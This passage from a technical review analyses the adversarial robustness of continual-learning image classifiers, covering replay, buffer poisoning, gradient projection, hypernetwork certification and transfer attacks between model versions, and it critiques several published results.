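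Kwon and Kim blamed the imbalance between old and new images. In their test with crescent-shaped clouds of data, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 26.0 percentage points, to 69.6%, when the classes were balanced, but by only 6.4, to 52.6%, when they were unbalanced. Attacked examples from the larger class pushed the boundary into the smaller one. Their plot of accuracy by task for ER on Split-CIFAR10 also shows that adversarial training improved robustness on hardly any task except the newest. This supports the suspicion that low averages such as 17.86% come mostly from the last task.

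Their remedy adversarially trains a separate, temporary network on only the new task and uses it to generate adversarial images. The main network then trains on these and on clean images, both new and stored. With 500 stored images, accuracy under attack was 23.43%, compared with 16.68% for standard adversarial training. But the main network never trains against attacks on itself, and the test used only four PGD steps, so AutoAttack might remove much of this gain.

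TABA (task-aware boundary augmentation), from *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, makes new training images by blending old ones with new ones:

$$\bar{x} = \lambda x_{\text{old}} + (1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{new}}$$

TABA blends the labels in the same proportion as the images, keeps $\lambda$ between 0.45 and 0.55, and uses only images that an attack fooled in the previous epoch. On CIFAR-10 with 2,000 stored images, it raised iCaRL's accuracy under AutoAttack from 16.71% to 19.74%. Cho and colleagues had no code to work from and could not reproduce the benefit. Their version scored 18.45% with $\lambda$ at 0.5 and 24.18% with $\lambda$ at 0, which leaves out the old image. The TABA row in their comparison uses $\lambda = 0$, so it does not measure the benefit of blending.

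TABA's focus on easily attacked images is consistent with Mi and colleagues' rule of leaving them out of the buffer, because TABA only blends such images during training. The TABA paper also found that adding them to the buffer reduced iCaRL's accuracy under AutoAttack from 16.71% to 10.88% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.99% to 6.51% on CIFAR-100.

### Attacks on the stored examples

An attacker can also tamper with the buffer. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, studied this for a classifier that sorts records of network traffic into harmless traffic and seven kinds of attack. Their attacker can poison the buffer by changing the stored records but has no access to the model. They didn't test FGSM, PGD or any other change to test inputs, so the results don't measure the robustness that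 adversarial training provides.

Replacing the label of every stored record with a wrong one reduced accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%. The "1%" in the headline result is the share of training records kept in the buffer, not the share of labels changed. The final accuracy is about what a classifier would score if it recognized only the last two classes, which make up 0.52% of the test records. Plain fine-tuning also scored 0.52%, so the fully mislabelled buffer was about as bad for accuracy as no buffer.

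A subtler attack changed the timing values in some stored records and labelled them harmless. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but attacks with the same timing pattern then passed as harmless. Ariffin and colleagues report success rates of 95% to 100%, based on six of nine measurements from a single random seed. The other three gave impossible rates of 150% to 220%, which they explain by saying that their estimate also counted ordinary errors and records altered in earlier rounds. The backdoor evidently worked, but counting the altered records that each model labelled harmless would give a more reliable rate.

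## Gradient projection and separate weights for each task

Replay keeps correcting the network's behaviour around old images. Parameter isolation instead leaves the weights behind an old task alone. Suppose training freezes every weight that task 1 uses, and the classifier receives the task's name at test time. Let $\theta_1$ be those weights just after task 1 and $\theta_1'$ the same weights at the end of the sequence. Then

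$$f(x;\theta_1') = f(x;\theta_1) \quad \text{for every image } x$$

This holds for attacked images as well as clean ones. The attacker can choose from the same images as before, and the network's output and gradient for each one are unchanged. Robust accuracy on task 1 therefore can't change, so its robust backward transfer is exactly zero.

Isolation preserves the network's robustness on earlier tasks but doesn't improve it. If the network scored 0% under PGD after task 1, it still scores 0% on that task at the end. Isolation can also make later tasks harder to learn robustly. If PackNet frees half of the available weights after each task, it can train only a sixteenth of the network's weights on the fifth task, although it can also use the frozen weights.

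### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee fails if anything that affects the output keeps changing. Shared layers can cause this, as can batch normalisation, even when every weight is frozen. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a running mean from each value and divides by a running standard deviation, and both statistics normally keep updating during training.

Suppose the final score is a unit's value minus its running mean, and an image is classified correctly when its score is positive. After task 1 the mean is 0. An image from task 1 gives a value of 1, which an attack can lower to 0.5, so it is classified correctly with or without the attack. If later tasks move the mean to 0.6, the clean image scores 0.4 and is still classified correctly, but the attacked one scores −0.1 and is misclassified. Storing separate statistics for each task prevents this.

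The guarantee also fails if the classifier has to work out the task for itself. One common rule runs the image through every task's network and chooses the one with the lowest entropy,

$$\psi_t(x) = -\sum_j p_j^{(t)}(x)\,\log p_j^{(t)}(x)$$

where $p_j^{(t)}$ is the probability that task $t$'s network gives class $j$. Low entropy means high confidence. Suppose the right network gives its two classes probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, for an entropy of 0.33, and another task's network gives 0.80 and 0.20, for an entropy of 0.50. An attack changes these to 0.85 and 0.15 (0.42) and to 0.95 and 0.05 (0.20). The right network still gives the right answer, but the system now uses the other one.

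Each new task adds another network that an attacker can make overconfident, so robust accuracy on task 1 can fall as the number of tasks grows, even if task 1's network never changes.

### Attack tests of isolated weights

Published tests of strict isolation under FGSM, PGD or AutoAttack are hard to find. *A continual learning survey* (2019) describes PackNet and HAT, which learns an attention mask over the network's units for each task, but it compares their accuracy and forgetting, not their robustness. Khan and colleagues attacked XdG, but their XdG networks behaved like networks trained with plain fine-tuning.

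Prompt-based methods are a more recent form of partial isolation. They keep a large pretrained transformer frozen and learn prompts, small sets of extra inputs that steer it. *Is Parameter Isolation Better for Prompt-Based Continual Learning?* (2026) explains that L2P learns a pool of prompts, and that CODA-Prompt assembles a prompt for each image from learned components. An attacker who changes the image can therefore also change the prompt, so freezing the transformer does not by itself guarantee robustness.

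*Attack On Prompt* (2024) tested these methods against backdoors. The attack succeeded more than 96% of the time against DualPrompt and slightly more often against L2P, while its success rate against CODA-Prompt was the lowest and most variable. These results show that a frozen transformer doesn't prevent a backdoor, but they don't measure resistance to small changes in test images.

*Dynamic Siamese Expansion Framework for Improving Robustness in Online Continual Learning* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing separate weights under attack. The method adds a small "expert" to a pretrained vision transformer for each task and freezes that expert afterwards. Part of the transformer continues to train, so the features that the old experts receive change. Extra loss terms keep the experts' outputs and features close to their earlier values.

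On Split-CIFAR10, Ye and colleagues' method scored 90.72% on clean images, 79.79% under PGD and 90.90% under AutoAttack. On Split-TinyImageNet, it also scored slightly higher under AutoAttack (60.80%) than on clean images (60.21%). AutoAttack only turns right answers into wrong ones, so it can't raise accuracy on the same model and images. Something in the test didn't work, and the PGD scores are at best an upper limit on robustness. The method was compared mainly with replay. A comparison with a fully frozen transformer would have shown how much the changing features hurt performance.

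### Projecting updates away from old tasks

Gradient projection lets tasks share weights but restricts how those weights can change. GPM tries to keep each layer's output the same for old images. Let each row of $X^l$ be the input that one old image sends to layer $l$, and let $\Delta W^l$ be the later change in that layer's weights. The constraint is

$$X^l\,\Delta W^l = 0$$

The layer's output depends on $X^l W^l$, so it stays the same, and so does the next layer's input. If the constraint holds at every layer, the network's final output for those images cannot change.

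With enough varied old images, the only way to keep the network's outputs on them exactly the same is to leave the weights unchanged. GPM therefore uses singular value decomposition to rank directions by how strongly the old images activate them, and protects only the strongest. On the MNIST benchmarks, Ru and colleagues protected enough directions to capture 95% of the squared size of $X^l$ in the first layer listed and 99% in the other two.

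Fixing the output at clean images doesn't fix it at attacked ones. Ru and colleagues' DGP (double gradient projection) adds a second constraint to keep the output's gradient with respect to the image the same:

$$\frac{\partial X^l}{\partial X}\,\Delta W^l = 0$$

Here $X$ is the original image, and the derivative measures how the layer's input changes with each pixel. In the one-dimensional example from the section on weight penalties, GPM would protect only $a$, while DGP would also protect $b$.

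ReLU units pass positive values and block negative ones. If both constraints held exactly in a network of these units, the old and new networks would give the same outputs throughout the region around each protected image where no unit switches between passing and blocking. An attack that moves the image outside this region could still exploit a new weakness.

DGP relies on another defence to create robustness by making the gradients small, and then tries to keep them small. In most of their experiments, Ru and colleagues used input gradient regularization, which penalizes the gradient of the loss, whereas DGP holds the gradient of the output fixed. The loss gradient depends only on the output and the output's gradient, so keeping both the same also keeps the loss gradient the same.

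### A separate first layer for each task

The second constraint is especially strict at the first layer, whose input is the image. The derivative of the image with respect to itself is the identity matrix, so the constraint becomes $\Delta W^1 = 0$. A shared first layer would therefore have to stay frozen after the first task, which is why Ru and colleagues gave each task its own first layer.

On the MNIST benchmarks, about 75% of the weights each task uses belong to that task alone. The network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and ten outputs, so the separate first layer has 200,704 weights and the shared layers have 68,096. On Split-CIFAR100, the separate first layer has only 1,536 weights, although each task also has its own final layer.

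Plain fine-tuning also used separate first layers for each task, but its accuracy on clean rotated digits averaged only 32.3% after ten tasks. Keeping three quarters of a task's weights fixed therefore did not protect the task from changes to the other quarter.

Batch normalisation may cause another problem on Split-miniImageNet. Ru and colleagues fixed its learned scale and shift after the first task, but they describe its mean and variance as tracked during training and don't mention separate copies for each task. If all tasks shared these statistics, the outputs for old images could drift even when the weights satisfied both constraints.

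### What compression gives up

The full second constraint takes a lot of computation. For a hidden layer with 256 inputs, each MNIST image contributes a matrix of 784 rows and 256 columns, so 300 images give 235,200 rows. Ru and colleagues add each image's rows together, which leaves 300 rows. DGP therefore tries to preserve the sum of the gradients over all pixels rather than the gradient for each pixel.

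The sum measures how the output responds when every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount. Attacks usually brighten some pixels and darken others. Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5, and the first layer passes them on unchanged. The next layer computes

$$s = x_1 + x_2 = 1$$

Later training changes its weights from $(1, 1)$ to $(11, -9)$. The score for this image is still $5.5 - 4.5 = 1$, and the weights still add up to 2, so both GPM's constraint and the compressed constraint hold. But the smallest per-pixel change that can bring the score to zero has fallen from $1/2 = 0.5$ to $1/20 = 0.05$, which the full constraint would have prevented.

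Real networks have many protected images, each with different active units, so their summed gradients restrict more directions than in this example. Ru and colleagues found the compressed version good enough in their experiments. They also tracked the cosine similarity between old and new gradients for images from the first task, which declined only slowly with DGP. Cosine similarity detects changes in a gradient's direction but not its size, so it would still be 1 if every weight in the example grew tenfold.

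### The cost in room to learn

Later tasks cannot use the directions that DGP protects. A layer with 256 inputs has 256 independent directions, and DGP protects two sets of them for each task. Once all of them are protected, the layer can no longer be updated. DGP then keeps the strongest directions and releases the rest, which makes room for new tasks but leaves old ones less protected.

Krukowski and colleagues criticize DGP for storing large amounts of gradient information for each task. This storage has a limit, however many tasks the network learns. A layer with 256 inputs never needs more than 256 vectors of 256 numbers. The limit grows with the square of the number of inputs, so wide layers need much more storage.

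### Eight methods under AutoAttack

Ru and colleagues combined eight training methods with input gradient regularization. A-GEM is a version of GEM that needs less computation, and OGD (orthogonal gradient descent) is an earlier projection method. These are the final average accuracies under AutoAttack, with an epsilon of 20/255 on the MNIST benchmarks and 2/255 on the others. Krukowski and colleagues read the Split-miniImageNet figures from Ru and colleagues' plot.

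| Method | Permuted MNIST (%) | Rotated MNIST (%) | Split-CIFAR100 (%) | Split-miniImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every image | about 10 | about 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Perfect on the last task, constant answers on the others | about 19 | about 19 | 19 | 28 |
| Plain fine-tuning (SGD) | 14.1 | 14.1 | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| SI | 14.3 | 13.9 | 13.0 | 20.4 |
| EWC | 39.4 | 45.1 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
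| GEM | 12.1 | 11.9 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| A-GEM | 14.1 | 14.1 | 12.6 | 19.0 |
| OGD | 19.7 | 19.7 | 11.8 | 17.9 |
| GPM | 70.4 | 68.8 | 34.4 | 26.3 |
| DGP | 81.6 | 81.6 | 36.6 | 32.1 |

On Split-miniImageNet, always choosing the same class is a baseline that EWC, at 21.3%, barely beats. All the other methods except GPM and DGP are also within about two points of that baseline. GPM is clearly above it but below the 28% that a network could reach by remembering only the last task. Only DGP exceeds 28%, and its 32.1% is only 12 points above the baseline.

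GPM and DGP are the most useful pair to compare because they share a network, a defence and the first constraint. On both MNIST benchmarks, their average accuracy under AutoAttack just after learning a task is similar, at about 78% to 80% for GPM and 80% to 82% for DGP. By the end of training, GPM has lost 10 to 11 points on earlier tasks and DGP has lost almost none. The second constraint therefore appears to preserve robustness on earlier tasks in these benchmarks.

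The effect is less clear on Split-CIFAR100, where GPM loses 13 points under AutoAttack and DGP loses 12. Under PGD, GPM loses 17 points and DGP loses 9, but GPM also starts higher, at about 52% compared with 47%. DGP's final accuracy is less than three points higher than GPM's under either attack.

OGD's low scores show that projection does not automatically preserve accuracy, let alone robustness. On Permuted MNIST, OGD also loses accuracy on clean images, ending at 46.8%, compared with 97.2% for GPM. One difference is that each vector OGD stores blocks a single direction in the space of all the network's weights, while each vector GPM stores blocks one input direction for every unit in a layer, which means 256 weight directions on these networks.

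### Whether defences interfere with protection against forgetting

Ru and colleagues suggest that existing defences and continual-learning methods may be incompatible, because many of the protected networks forget clean images almost as fast as networks trained with plain fine-tuning. For example, EWC and gradient regularization each add a term to the loss, and the two terms can pull the weights in different directions.

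The EWC scores only partly support this. EWC's clean accuracy on Permuted MNIST is 84.9%, far above plain fine-tuning's 36.8%, but on Split-miniImageNet the two are about equal, at 29.9% and 30.8%. SI stays close to plain fine-tuning throughout, but a penalty that is too weak would give the same result. To separate conflict from poor tuning, researchers would need to run each method without the defence on the same networks.

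Ru and colleagues provide better evidence because they used the same continual-learning method, GPM, with different defences. One was defensive distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher's output probabilities. On Permuted MNIST, clean accuracy fell faster with distillation than with gradient regularization or adversarial training. The choice of defence can therefore affect how well GPM prevents forgetting.

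Krukowski and colleagues make the stronger claim that Ru and colleagues observed the projection itself making a model more susceptible to attack. Ru and colleagues' paper does not report this, and Krukowski and colleagues' own supplement describes DGP as more resilient than GEM and GPM.

The networks trained with gradient projection also measured as less vulnerable than the one trained with plain fine-tuning. On Rotated MNIST, AutoAttack overturns 56% of plain fine-tuning's correct answers, 29% of GPM's and 17% of DGP's. The fine-tuned network retains much less of what it learned, so its figure covers a different set of images, but these results don't suggest that projection increases vulnerability.

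### New-task training as an attack on the weights

*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes training on a new task as an implicit attack on what the network learned before. Unlike a usual adversarial attack, it is unintentional and changes the weights rather than the image.

If training on the old task has reached a minimum, moving the weights by $\Delta\theta$ raises the old loss by approximately

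$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)}{d}$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss with respect to the weights, $\operatorname{tr}(H)$ is its total curvature and $d$ is the number of weights. The alignment $\alpha$ compares the damage with the damage from a random change of the same size. Random changes have an average $\alpha$ of 1.

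Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and the old task's loss curves in only one direction. A random change to the weights would have about 0.1% of its squared length in that direction. If a new task's update has 10% there, $\alpha$ is 100 and the old task's loss rises 100 times as much as it would under a random change of the same length.

Peng and colleagues found that nearly 10% of an update fell on the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature, and that $\alpha$ was around 1,000. The alignment appeared even when the first task was classifying photographs and the second was judging the sentiment of text, so similarity between the tasks' data can't fully explain it.

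Their explanation is that training on the old task leaves weight matrices with only a few strong directions. Forward signals and backward gradients both pass through these matrices, so the new updates and the old task's sensitive directions are confined to the same small space. The proof covers only the first step of training in deep linear networks, with new data made by randomly rotating the old data.

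Projection methods such as GPM reduce $\alpha$ from about 1,000 to about 100. They limit the alignment that comes from forward signals but not from backward ones. Peng and colleagues' addition, backGP, also keeps updates away from the directions in which a layer's output affects the old loss. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, adding backGP to GPM and another regularizer raised final clean accuracy from 77.56% to 89.75%. Average forgetting fell from 14.89 points to 0.35, while accuracy on each task just after learning it dropped by about two points.

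None of these experiments included attacks on images, so they do not show whether backGP preserves robustness. The two kinds of damage can occur separately. Freezing a network protects its weights, but the network may still fail under FGSM. In the one-dimensional example, moving $b$ left the old loss unchanged but destroyed the classifier's robustness.

There is still a reason to test backGP under PGD. GPM limits changes for the inputs a layer receives from old images, and an attack changes those inputs. The backward constraint limits which changes in a layer's output can affect the result, whatever the layer's input. backGP might therefore protect attacked images better, provided the attack doesn't change the important output directions too much.

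### SHIELD's generated weights

*SHIELD* is closer to strict isolation because every task gets a full set of weights. It does not store them directly. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates them from a short list of numbers for each task:

$$\theta_t = \mathcal{H}(e_t;\Phi)$$

Here $e_t$ is the list for task $t$, which stays fixed after that task. $\Phi$ is the hypernetwork's weights, which all tasks share. Training on a new task changes $\Phi$, which can change the weights generated for old tasks. To limit this, the loss penalizes the average squared difference between the old tasks' weights before and after an update. If that difference were zero, the argument for frozen weights would apply exactly.

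*SHIELD* with Interval MixUp forgets very little on clean images. On Split-miniImageNet, it lost about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on earlier tasks, while DGP lost about 5. Krukowski and colleagues report these backward transfers as −0.18 for *SHIELD* and −0.05 for DGP, but the first is in percentage points and the second is a fraction.

The hypernetwork does not always save space, however. In a smaller version for Permuted MNIST, each generated network has two hidden layers of 50 units, or about 42,000 weights. Storing ten such networks separately would take 0.42 million numbers, compared with 2.8 million for the hypernetwork. It would also prevent forgetting entirely, so it would be a useful comparison.

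### Training on intervals

*SHIELD* trains each generated network with interval bound propagation, the layer-by-layer calculation behind its certified scores. If the ranges entering a layer have centres $\mu$ and radii $r$, the ranges of its outputs before activation have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. For the two-input classifier with score $2x_1 - 3x_2$ and the cat at $(0.6,\ 0.3)$, the centre is 0.3. With an epsilon of 0.05 the radius is $0.05 \times 5 = 0.25$, so the score lies between 0.05 and 0.55 and no permitted change can alter the answer. With an epsilon of 0.1 the range is −0.2 to 0.8, which provides no such proof.

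These limits are exact for a single linear layer. In deeper networks they can be far too wide, because the method treats units as if they could vary independently. For example, if two units copy the same pixel and a unit in the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but the calculated range has a radius of $2\varepsilon$.

The training loss combines ordinary cross-entropy with a worst-case term that uses the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for all the others. Because it uses these limits, *SHIELD* never has to generate attacked images. The weight of the worst-case term rises from zero to half the total by the middle of training, while epsilon grows from zero to its final value.

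Interval MixUp replaces each training image with a blend of two, $\lambda x_a + (1-\lambda)x_b$, and reduces the permitted change to

$$\varepsilon' = |2\lambda - 1|\,\varepsilon$$

A blend of 80% of one image and 20% of another gets 60% of the usual epsilon, and an equal blend gets none. The loss for each label is weighted by its image's share of the blend. The smaller ranges grow less as they pass through the network, so the calculated limits are tighter.

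### How much of SHIELD's lead comes from its defence

With Interval MixUp, *SHIELD* scores 57.9% under AutoAttack on Split-miniImageNet and 63.08% on Split-CIFAR100, compared with 32.1% and 36.6% for DGP. On Permuted MNIST, it scores slightly lower than DGP, at 80.08% against 81.6%. The Split-miniImageNet score comes from two runs with a spread of 3.08 points, which is small compared with its 25.8-point lead over DGP.

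About half of *SHIELD*'s 26-point lead on Split-miniImageNet comes from higher clean accuracy (62.67% against 44.8%). *SHIELD* also keeps a larger share of its correct answers under attack (92% against 72%). But the networks differ, and *SHIELD* has separate weights for every task at every layer.

When Krukowski and colleagues removed interval training's worst-case term from the loss on Split-CIFAR100, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 63.08% to 56.58%. The network trained without this term still beat DGP by 20 points, so interval training accounts for only about a quarter of *SHIELD*'s lead. Forgetting on clean images also rose from 0.41 points to 8.39, which may explain some of the 6.5-point drop under attack.

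The 56.58% is surprisingly high for a network with almost no defence. AutoAttack overturned only 12% of its correct answers. On TinyImageNet split into 40 tasks, the undefended hypernetwork HNET also kept an accuracy of 46.37%, compared with 51.78% for *SHIELD*. Either these networks are unusually hard to attack at 2/255, or the attack was weaker than its listed settings suggest. Attacking an ordinarily trained copy of the same network on a single task would help show which explanation is right.

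The proofs from interval training don't necessarily cover the attacks in the comparison, because AutoAttack used a larger epsilon than training did. *SHIELD* used an epsilon of 0.005 for training on Split-CIFAR100 and 2/255, or about 0.008, for AutoAttack. On the MNIST benchmarks, AutoAttack's epsilon was about eight times the training value. With Interval MixUp, a smaller version trained with 25/255, or about 0.1, reached 88.43% accuracy under AutoAttack on Permuted MNIST, compared with 80.91% without it, but its clean accuracy fell from 93.58% to 90.71%.

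### An error in the preservation theorem

Krukowski and colleagues also offer a theorem about when later training preserves certified robustness. Let $M(x)$ be the certified margin for image $x$, meaning the lower limit for the correct class minus the highest upper limit among the others. Let $h$ be the later change in the weights generated for that task. The theorem states that certification survives if

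$$\left\| f(x;\theta+h) - f(x;\theta) \right\|_\infty \le \tfrac{1}{2}M(x)$$

The left side is the largest change in any output score at the clean image. It does not limit the change at attacked images, so the theorem is false as printed. The one-dimensional classifier is a counterexample because its output at $x_0$ stays the same while its answer a short distance away becomes wrong.

The first step of the published proof is correct, since the new scores for the clean image lie within the old limits widened by this change. The next step assumes that the new limits for the whole range of permitted images have moved by no more than the same amount. That does not follow, because the new weights may respond quite differently to the attacked images in the range. A smaller error is that the proof leaves a margin of zero, not the positive one it needs, when the change equals half the margin.

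One repair is to measure the largest change over all permitted images:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| f(x+\delta;\theta+h) - f(x+\delta;\theta) \right\|_\infty < \tfrac{1}{2}M(x)$$

The score for the correct class can then fall only by less than half the margin, and every other score can rise only by less than half, so the classifier still labels every permitted image correctly. This preserves robustness but not necessarily the interval certificate, because different weights can give the same outputs and still produce wider calculated ranges, as in the example of two units that copy one pixel.

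Krukowski and colleagues report that their condition held for 97.70% of initially certified images on Permuted MNIST, 95.63% on Rotated MNIST and 99.00% on Split-CIFAR100. They measured the change only at clean images, so these percentages show that the clean outputs were stable, but not that the images remained certified.

It is simpler to check directly by recalculating the limits with the final weights. Krukowski and colleagues did this when they plotted verified accuracy over the sequence of tasks, and with Interval MixUp it stayed close to clean accuracy. The plots use the best models from a single random seed, but they are better evidence than the theorem. The theorem's general idea is still sound, because most certificates with a clear margin will hold if the generated weights barely change.

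### When SHIELD has to infer the task

In the class-incremental setting, *SHIELD* chooses a task's network by the lowest-entropy rule. An answer counts as correct only if both the task and the class are right. The supplement by Krukowski and colleagues gives these results, shown here beside the task-incremental results with Interval MixUp:

| Benchmark | Task given, clean (%) | Task given, AutoAttack (%) | Task inferred, clean (%) | Task inferred, AutoAttack (%) |
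|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 97.96 | 80.08 | 97.46 | 79.76 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.32 | 82.91 | 42.32 | 36.90 |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 67.45 | 63.08 | 23.11 | 15.17 |
| Split-miniImageNet | 62.67 | 57.90 | 19.16 | 12.66 |

Inferring the task is easy on Permuted MNIST, where each task has its own shuffle of the pixels. On the other benchmarks, most of the loss occurs without an attack. The Rotated MNIST score is also stricter than a user might need, because a correctly recognized digit counts as an error if the system chose the wrong rotation.

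Having to infer the task appears to make the classifier more vulnerable on the two photographic benchmarks. AutoAttack overturns 6% to 8% of its correct answers when it is given the task, and about 34% when it has to infer the task. The images it gets right differ between the two settings, so task inference may not explain the whole increase. There is no similar increase on the MNIST benchmarks.

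Krukowski and colleagues do not state which network's gradients the attack followed. If the attack used only the correct task's network, it hardly tested the choice of task, and 15.17% and 12.66% may be too high. A stronger attack would lower the entropy of a wrong task's network while raising that of the correct one.

The interval certificate has the same gap, because it covers only the choice of class within a task. To certify the whole system, the correct network's highest entropy under any permitted change to the image would also have to be below the lowest entropy of every other network under any such change.

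## Attacks made on an earlier version of the classifier

If training freezes the weights used for a task, adversarial images made for that task on the first version of the classifier work just as well on the last, provided the classifier is given the task's identity. Weight penalties, distillation and replay also keep successive versions similar, though less strictly, so methods that reduce forgetting might also help old attacks work on later versions.

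The attacker has the weights of an old version of the classifier but not of the current one. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) lists server breaches and insiders as possible sources of such a leak, after which the owner replaces the model. The attacker makes adversarial images using the old version and tries them on the new one, which is called a transfer attack. Most research on transfer uses a separately trained network as the source. An old version of a continual learner is more closely related to the current model, because the current weights were trained starting from the old ones.

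Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, counted the images on which an old model withstood attack but its replacement did not. They found such images even when the replacement was more robust on average. They made a new attack for each model, so their count measures robustness lost against an attacker who has the current weights, not whether attacks made on the old model transfer to its replacement.

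### Alignment and steepness

Suppose later training changes the two-input classifier's score from $2x_1 - 3x_2$ to $3x_1 - 4x_2$. The old FGSM attack moved the cat from $(0.6,\ 0.3)$ to $(0.5,\ 0.4)$. On the new version, these points score 0.6 and −0.1, so the old attack still works. This is because FGSM uses only the signs of the weights, which have not changed.

If the new score were $3x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$ instead, the cat would score 0.4. The old attack would lower this only to 0.3, so the old image would not fool the classifier. This version would also be easy to fool with a new attack, which would move the cat to $(0.5,\ 0.2)$ and lower its score to −0.1.

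Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, separated the two influences with a linear approximation. If the attack's total length is at most $\varepsilon$, it raises the current model's loss by about

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x J_T\|\cos\phi$$

where $J_T$ is the current model's loss and $\phi$ is the angle between its gradient and the old version's. The size of the gradient measures how steep the current model's loss is, and $\cos\phi$ measures how well the two versions' weaknesses align. In a direct attack, made on the current model itself, $\cos\phi$ is 1. Protection against forgetting could increase the alignment. A steeper loss makes a model easier to fool with attacks from any source, and experiments in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) showed this pattern across many source networks and attack methods.

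### From the first version to the last

Kim and Lee tested attacks made on an earlier version of the classifier against four class-incremental methods without adversarial training. Their attack success rate is the share of images the final version classifies correctly that it misclassifies after the attack.

| Attack success rate (%) | FGSM, made on first version | FGSM, direct | AutoAttack, made on first version | AutoAttack, direct |
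|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST, iCaRL | 77.4 | 95.3 | 77.4 | 95.3 |
| Split-MNIST, GDumb | 7.6 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 15.0 |
| Split-MNIST, ER-ACE | 8.7 | 15.5 | 0.4 | 18.8 |
| Split-MNIST, ER-AML | 2.0 | 14.1 | 0.6 | 17.6 |
| Split-CIFAR100, iCaRL | 69.7 | 83.6 | 64.8 | 92.8 |
| Split-CIFAR100, GDumb | 70.1 | 80.2 | 11.0 | 96.8 |
| Split-CIFAR100, ER-ACE | 83.6 | 79.5 | 44.3 | 86.2 |
| Split-CIFAR100, ER-AML | 73.2 | 74.5 | 27.3 | 83.5 |

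On Split-CIFAR100, FGSM images made on the first version of the classifier were nearly as effective as direct ones, even though that version had been trained on only ten of the hundred classes. For iCaRL, the success rates were 69.7% and 83.6%, respectively. (The paper's text attributes these figures to GDumb, but its table lists them under iCaRL.) PGD images made on the first version were about as effective as FGSM images, probably because PGD's short steps made the two attacks similar.

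### Different test images for each version

Kim and Lee score each attack only on the classes learned by the version of the model it was made on. For Split-CIFAR100, they therefore use images from ten classes to score an attack made on the first version, but images from all hundred to score the direct attack. This difference could explain why ER-ACE appears more vulnerable to the old FGSM attack than to the direct one.

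It also affects their conclusion that attacks transfer better from more recent versions. Take iCaRL on Split-MNIST, where 22.6% of the final version's correct answers survived the attack from the first version. Suppose the attacks from every version left those same images of the first two digits standing and fooled the classifier on every image of the later digits. If each task contributes equally many correct answers, the success rate for an attack from version $a$ would be $1 - 0.226/a$:

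| FGSM success rate on iCaRL, Split-MNIST (%) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 (direct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 77.4 | 89.5 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 95.3 |
| Predicted from the change in test images | 77.4 | 88.7 | 92.5 | 94.4 | 95.5 |

The prediction is never off by more than one point, so the added digits can account for the whole rise. Scoring every attack on only the first two digits would show whether later versions are better sources of attacks.

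On Split-CIFAR100, only iCaRL's FGSM rates rise steadily from one version to the next. ER-ACE's rates fall from 85.3% for the second version to 74.6% for the third, and ER-AML's stay between 70% and 76%.

### Similarity between versions

Kim and Lee attribute transfer partly to the similarity between versions. On Split-MNIST, they compared versions using the cosine similarity of their weights and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks group the same images internally. Later versions were more similar to the final one by both measures, and attacks made on them achieved a larger share of the direct attack's success rate.

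The correlations are based on at most five versions per method, and anything else that rises from stage to stage would also correlate with transfer. The changing test images are one such factor. Similarity was also measured only on the first task's images, but the success rates cover more digits at each stage.

Research on separately built networks supports a link between how similar two networks are and how well attacks transfer between them. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, could predict the success of some transferred attacks with over 90% accuracy, but their results varied with the attack and the subset of data. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) also links transfer to similar gradients, but concludes that other factors play a part.

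### The asymmetry between stages 4 and 5

Similarity is the same in both directions, so on its own it should make attacks transfer equally well from old to new and from new to old. Kim and Lee found a difference when they ran PGD in both directions on Split-MNIST:

| Attack success rate (%) | iCaRL | GDumb | ER-ACE | ER-AML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made on version 4, tried on version 5 | 94.1 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 12.7 |
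| Made on version 5, tried on version 4 | 84.3 | 4.7 | 10.8 | 9.4 |

They attribute the gap to a gradual decline in robustness. To measure this decline, they averaged the size of the loss gradient with respect to each image, the quantity in the approximation above, over the images. On Split-MNIST, this average grew from stage to stage. So did the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights, though that measure can change without any change in robustness. In their account, versions of the classifier share the directions in which an attack works, and the loss becomes steeper along those directions as the network fits more classes.

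A steeper loss is a plausible cause, but forgetting can also make the loss steeper, because the loss gradient grows as the network assigns less probability to the right answer. The final version also has to distinguish ten digits, compared with eight for version 4. Measuring the same gradient in networks trained jointly on two, four, six, eight and ten digits would show how much of the growth comes from the number of classes.

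Version 4 may be a better source of attacks, rather than version 5 being a weaker target. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks made on simpler models usually transfer better, because those models' loss varies more smoothly. Comparing direct attacks on versions 4 and 5, scored on the same eight digits, would help decide between these explanations. GDumb has the largest relative gap even though it trains a fresh network at each stage, so the asymmetry doesn't depend on inherited weights.

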